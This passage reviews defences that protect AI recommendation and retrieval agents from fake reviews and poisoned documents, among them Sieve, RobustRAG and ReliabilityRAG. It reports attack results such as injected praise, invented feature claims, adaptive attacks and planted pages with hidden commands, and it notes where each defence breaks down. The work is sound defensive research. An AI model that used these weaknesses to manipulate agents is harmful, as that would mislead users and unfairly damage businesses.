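If an agent can't reliably recognise fake reviews, it can at least stop a large number of them from counting for more than a few. Hou and colleagues take this approach in Sieve, which rewrites a product's reviews before the agent ranks it:

1. A language model extracts each claim that links a concrete feature to an opinion, such as "the fan is quiet at night".
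2. It discards praise or criticism that mentions no feature, along with urgency, claims of popularity and promises to buy again.
3. It gives claims with the same meaning a common label, so that "quiet at night" and "I can sleep next to it" both count as praise for low noise.
4. For each label, it records whether anybody praised the product and whether anybody criticised it. It does not record how many people did.
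5. The ranking model receives this profile in place of the reviews.

Forty customers who praise a quiet fan therefore have the same effect as one, whereas the toaster recommender that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed would count all forty.

Sieve worked well against empty praise. When an attacker added a sentence of praise to every review of the last-placed product, the product rose only two places with either GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5. When the attacker knew how Sieve worked and wrote the praise accordingly, the product rose five places with GPT-5.5 and seven with Qwen3.5.

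Merging seems to matter more than discarding. Without the merging in step 4, the product rose 13 and 17 places, although step 2 should already have removed the added praise. Apparently, either some of the praise got through or the ranking model placed the product higher when given a list of claims instead of the original reviews.

Invented claims about features are harder to stop. The table gives the number of places that the product gained:

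| Share of reviews altered | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, Sieve | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

With Sieve, altering five times as many reviews gained the attacker only four more places. But the first fifth of the reviews did most of the damage, and Sieve helped little there. Altering a fifth of the reviews is also the most realistic case for an established product. At that level, SafeGEO, another defence in the comparison, did just as well as Sieve with GPT-5.5, though it did much worse when the attacker altered more reviews.

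Merging removes repetition but leaves the claim in place. If one fake review describes a noisy fan as silent, the profile shows praise for low noise, and 39 more fakes making the same claim do not change the profile. Hou and colleagues state that Sieve does not check whether claims are true.

Merging can make a single false claim more powerful. Suppose a hotel has 200 reviews, one of them a rival's false report of bedbugs. A person who reads all 200 might attribute that report to bad luck or malice. But in a profile that records only whether anybody complained, the hotel looks the same as one where 50 guests found bedbugs. Merging removes honest agreement along with fake agreement, although the number of independent complaints is often the most useful information in a set of reviews.

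In the researchers' tests, Sieve did not make recommendations worse when there was no attack. The share of the top ten products that a judging model considered a good match rose from 56% to 57%. With GPT-5.5, Sieve used about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per recommendation, compared with 87,000 without it, and took 23 seconds instead of 20. A shop could cut the delay by preparing the profiles in advance. It could also count the unconnected accounts behind each claim, which would again distinguish one complaint from 50, but an agent that sees only the text can't do that.

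### Answering from each source separately

Another way to limit a fake page's influence is to keep it away from the other pages until the end. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a method called RobustRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents that a search has returned. Normally the model reads all the documents together, so one of them can colour how it understands the rest. RobustRAG works differently:

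1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, which may contain only one passage each.
2. Have the model answer the question once per group, without seeing the other groups.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, and count how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
4. Keep the keywords that appear in enough answers, and have the model write a final answer from these keywords without looking at the passages again.

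Suppose an agent asks whether a hotel has free parking and finds ten pages. Nine say that parking is free, and one planted page says that it costs €40 a day. The model answers from each page separately, so "free" appears in nine answers and "€40" in one. Even if the planted page repeats its claim 50 times or contains a hidden command, it affects only one of the ten answers. A second version of the method combines the model's predictions word by word instead of counting keywords.

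Such limits make it possible to prove that an attack will fail. With no attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of one set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever a limited number of malicious passages contained, even if the attacker knew how the method worked. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested were small or old, including GPT-3.5, but the guarantee should carry over to newer ones because it comes mostly from the counting.

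Using larger groups requires fewer model calls but weakens the protection. With six passages in three groups of two, one malicious passage can corrupt one of the three answers. Two malicious passages in different groups can corrupt two answers, a majority, even though the other four passages are harmless.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that counting keywords loses too much information, especially when the answer is long. Their method also has the model answer from each document separately, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the agent reads only those. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher, on the assumption that high positions are harder for an attacker to reach.

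Ten documents require ten separate answers and 45 comparisons. The program can then check all 1,024 possible sets almost instantly. The number of sets doubles with each extra document, so for long lists Shen and colleagues check random samples instead.

The method has been proven to almost certainly exclude every malicious document if at most a fifth of a long list is malicious and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. If the checker never makes a mistake, the limit rises to just under half. The paper's checker was about 91% accurate on ordinary sentence pairs but only 70% on pairs designed to be difficult, so the stronger guarantee does not apply in practice.

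### Voting needs an honest majority

All these methods assume that honest sources outnumber malicious ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a more recent defence that compares a model's internal representations of the retrieved documents, states this as its first assumption. Xiang and colleagues explain that the assumption is hard to avoid because, if an attacker controls most of the relevant passages and can write anything in them, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. Only honest pages that help answer the question count towards the majority.

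Most published tests stay well within this limit. Xiang and colleagues concentrated on cases with one malicious passage in ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a proof, retrieves eight texts by default and poisons 20% of them, rounded down to one.

One in ten may be realistic on the open web for a question that thousands of sites answer, but it is much less realistic for a new hotel. In the earlier example, six of the hotel's ten reviews were fake, so a vote among all ten would return whatever the spammer group wanted.

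A defence based on agreement can favour an attacker who supplies most of the documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) scores a document as more trustworthy if it shares more vocabulary with the rest of the retrieved set. Its analysis predicts that once more than half of the documents are malicious, the method will keep those and drop the honest ones. In practice, when 80% of the documents were malicious, the most trusted document was a malicious one for 63% of the questions in one collection, but for only 32% and 12% in two others. The malicious documents were not always more alike than the honest ones, so they did not always reinforce one another.

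Even an honest majority may not be enough when the question is a matter of taste. *RAGSentinel* also assumes that the honest documents broadly agree, which is reasonable for "Does the hotel have free parking?" but not for "Which hotel in this town is best?" Suppose an agent finds ten pages, three of them from a campaign:

| Hotel | Honest pages that recommend it | Fake pages that recommend it |
|---|---|---|
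| A | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, D, E and F | 1 each | 0 |
| X | 0 | 3 |

Seven of the ten pages are honest, but hotel X wins with three votes because the honest writers have different favourites. *SMSR* (2026) describes a similar problem in defences for an agent's memory. If a program counts answers as the same only when their wording matches, honest answers that agree but are worded differently split the vote, and a minority with matching wording wins. Grouping the answers by meaning cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 38%. But grouping can't help in the hotel example, because the honest pages favour different hotels.

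Requiring a hotel to win more than half of the votes would leave the agent with nothing to recommend here. The agent would do better to take votes only on factual questions, such as the price, the distance to the beach or whether the lift works, and then rank the hotels by what its user cares about. Ten honest guides with ten different favourites should still agree on most of those facts. This leaves the attacker with fewer useful lies, because other guests can contradict a false claim about the lift more easily than a claim that the hotel has a wonderful atmosphere.

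Knowing who runs the pages can also restore the majority to the honest ones. If five fake pages and four honest ones disagree about whether a hotel has a pool, a majority vote favors the fake pages five to four. If the agent learns that the five share an owner and counts them as one source, the vote favors the honest pages four to one. But the agent can rarely discover such links from the nine pages alone, and if the campaign used five unconnected sites, the vote stays at five to four for the fake pages.
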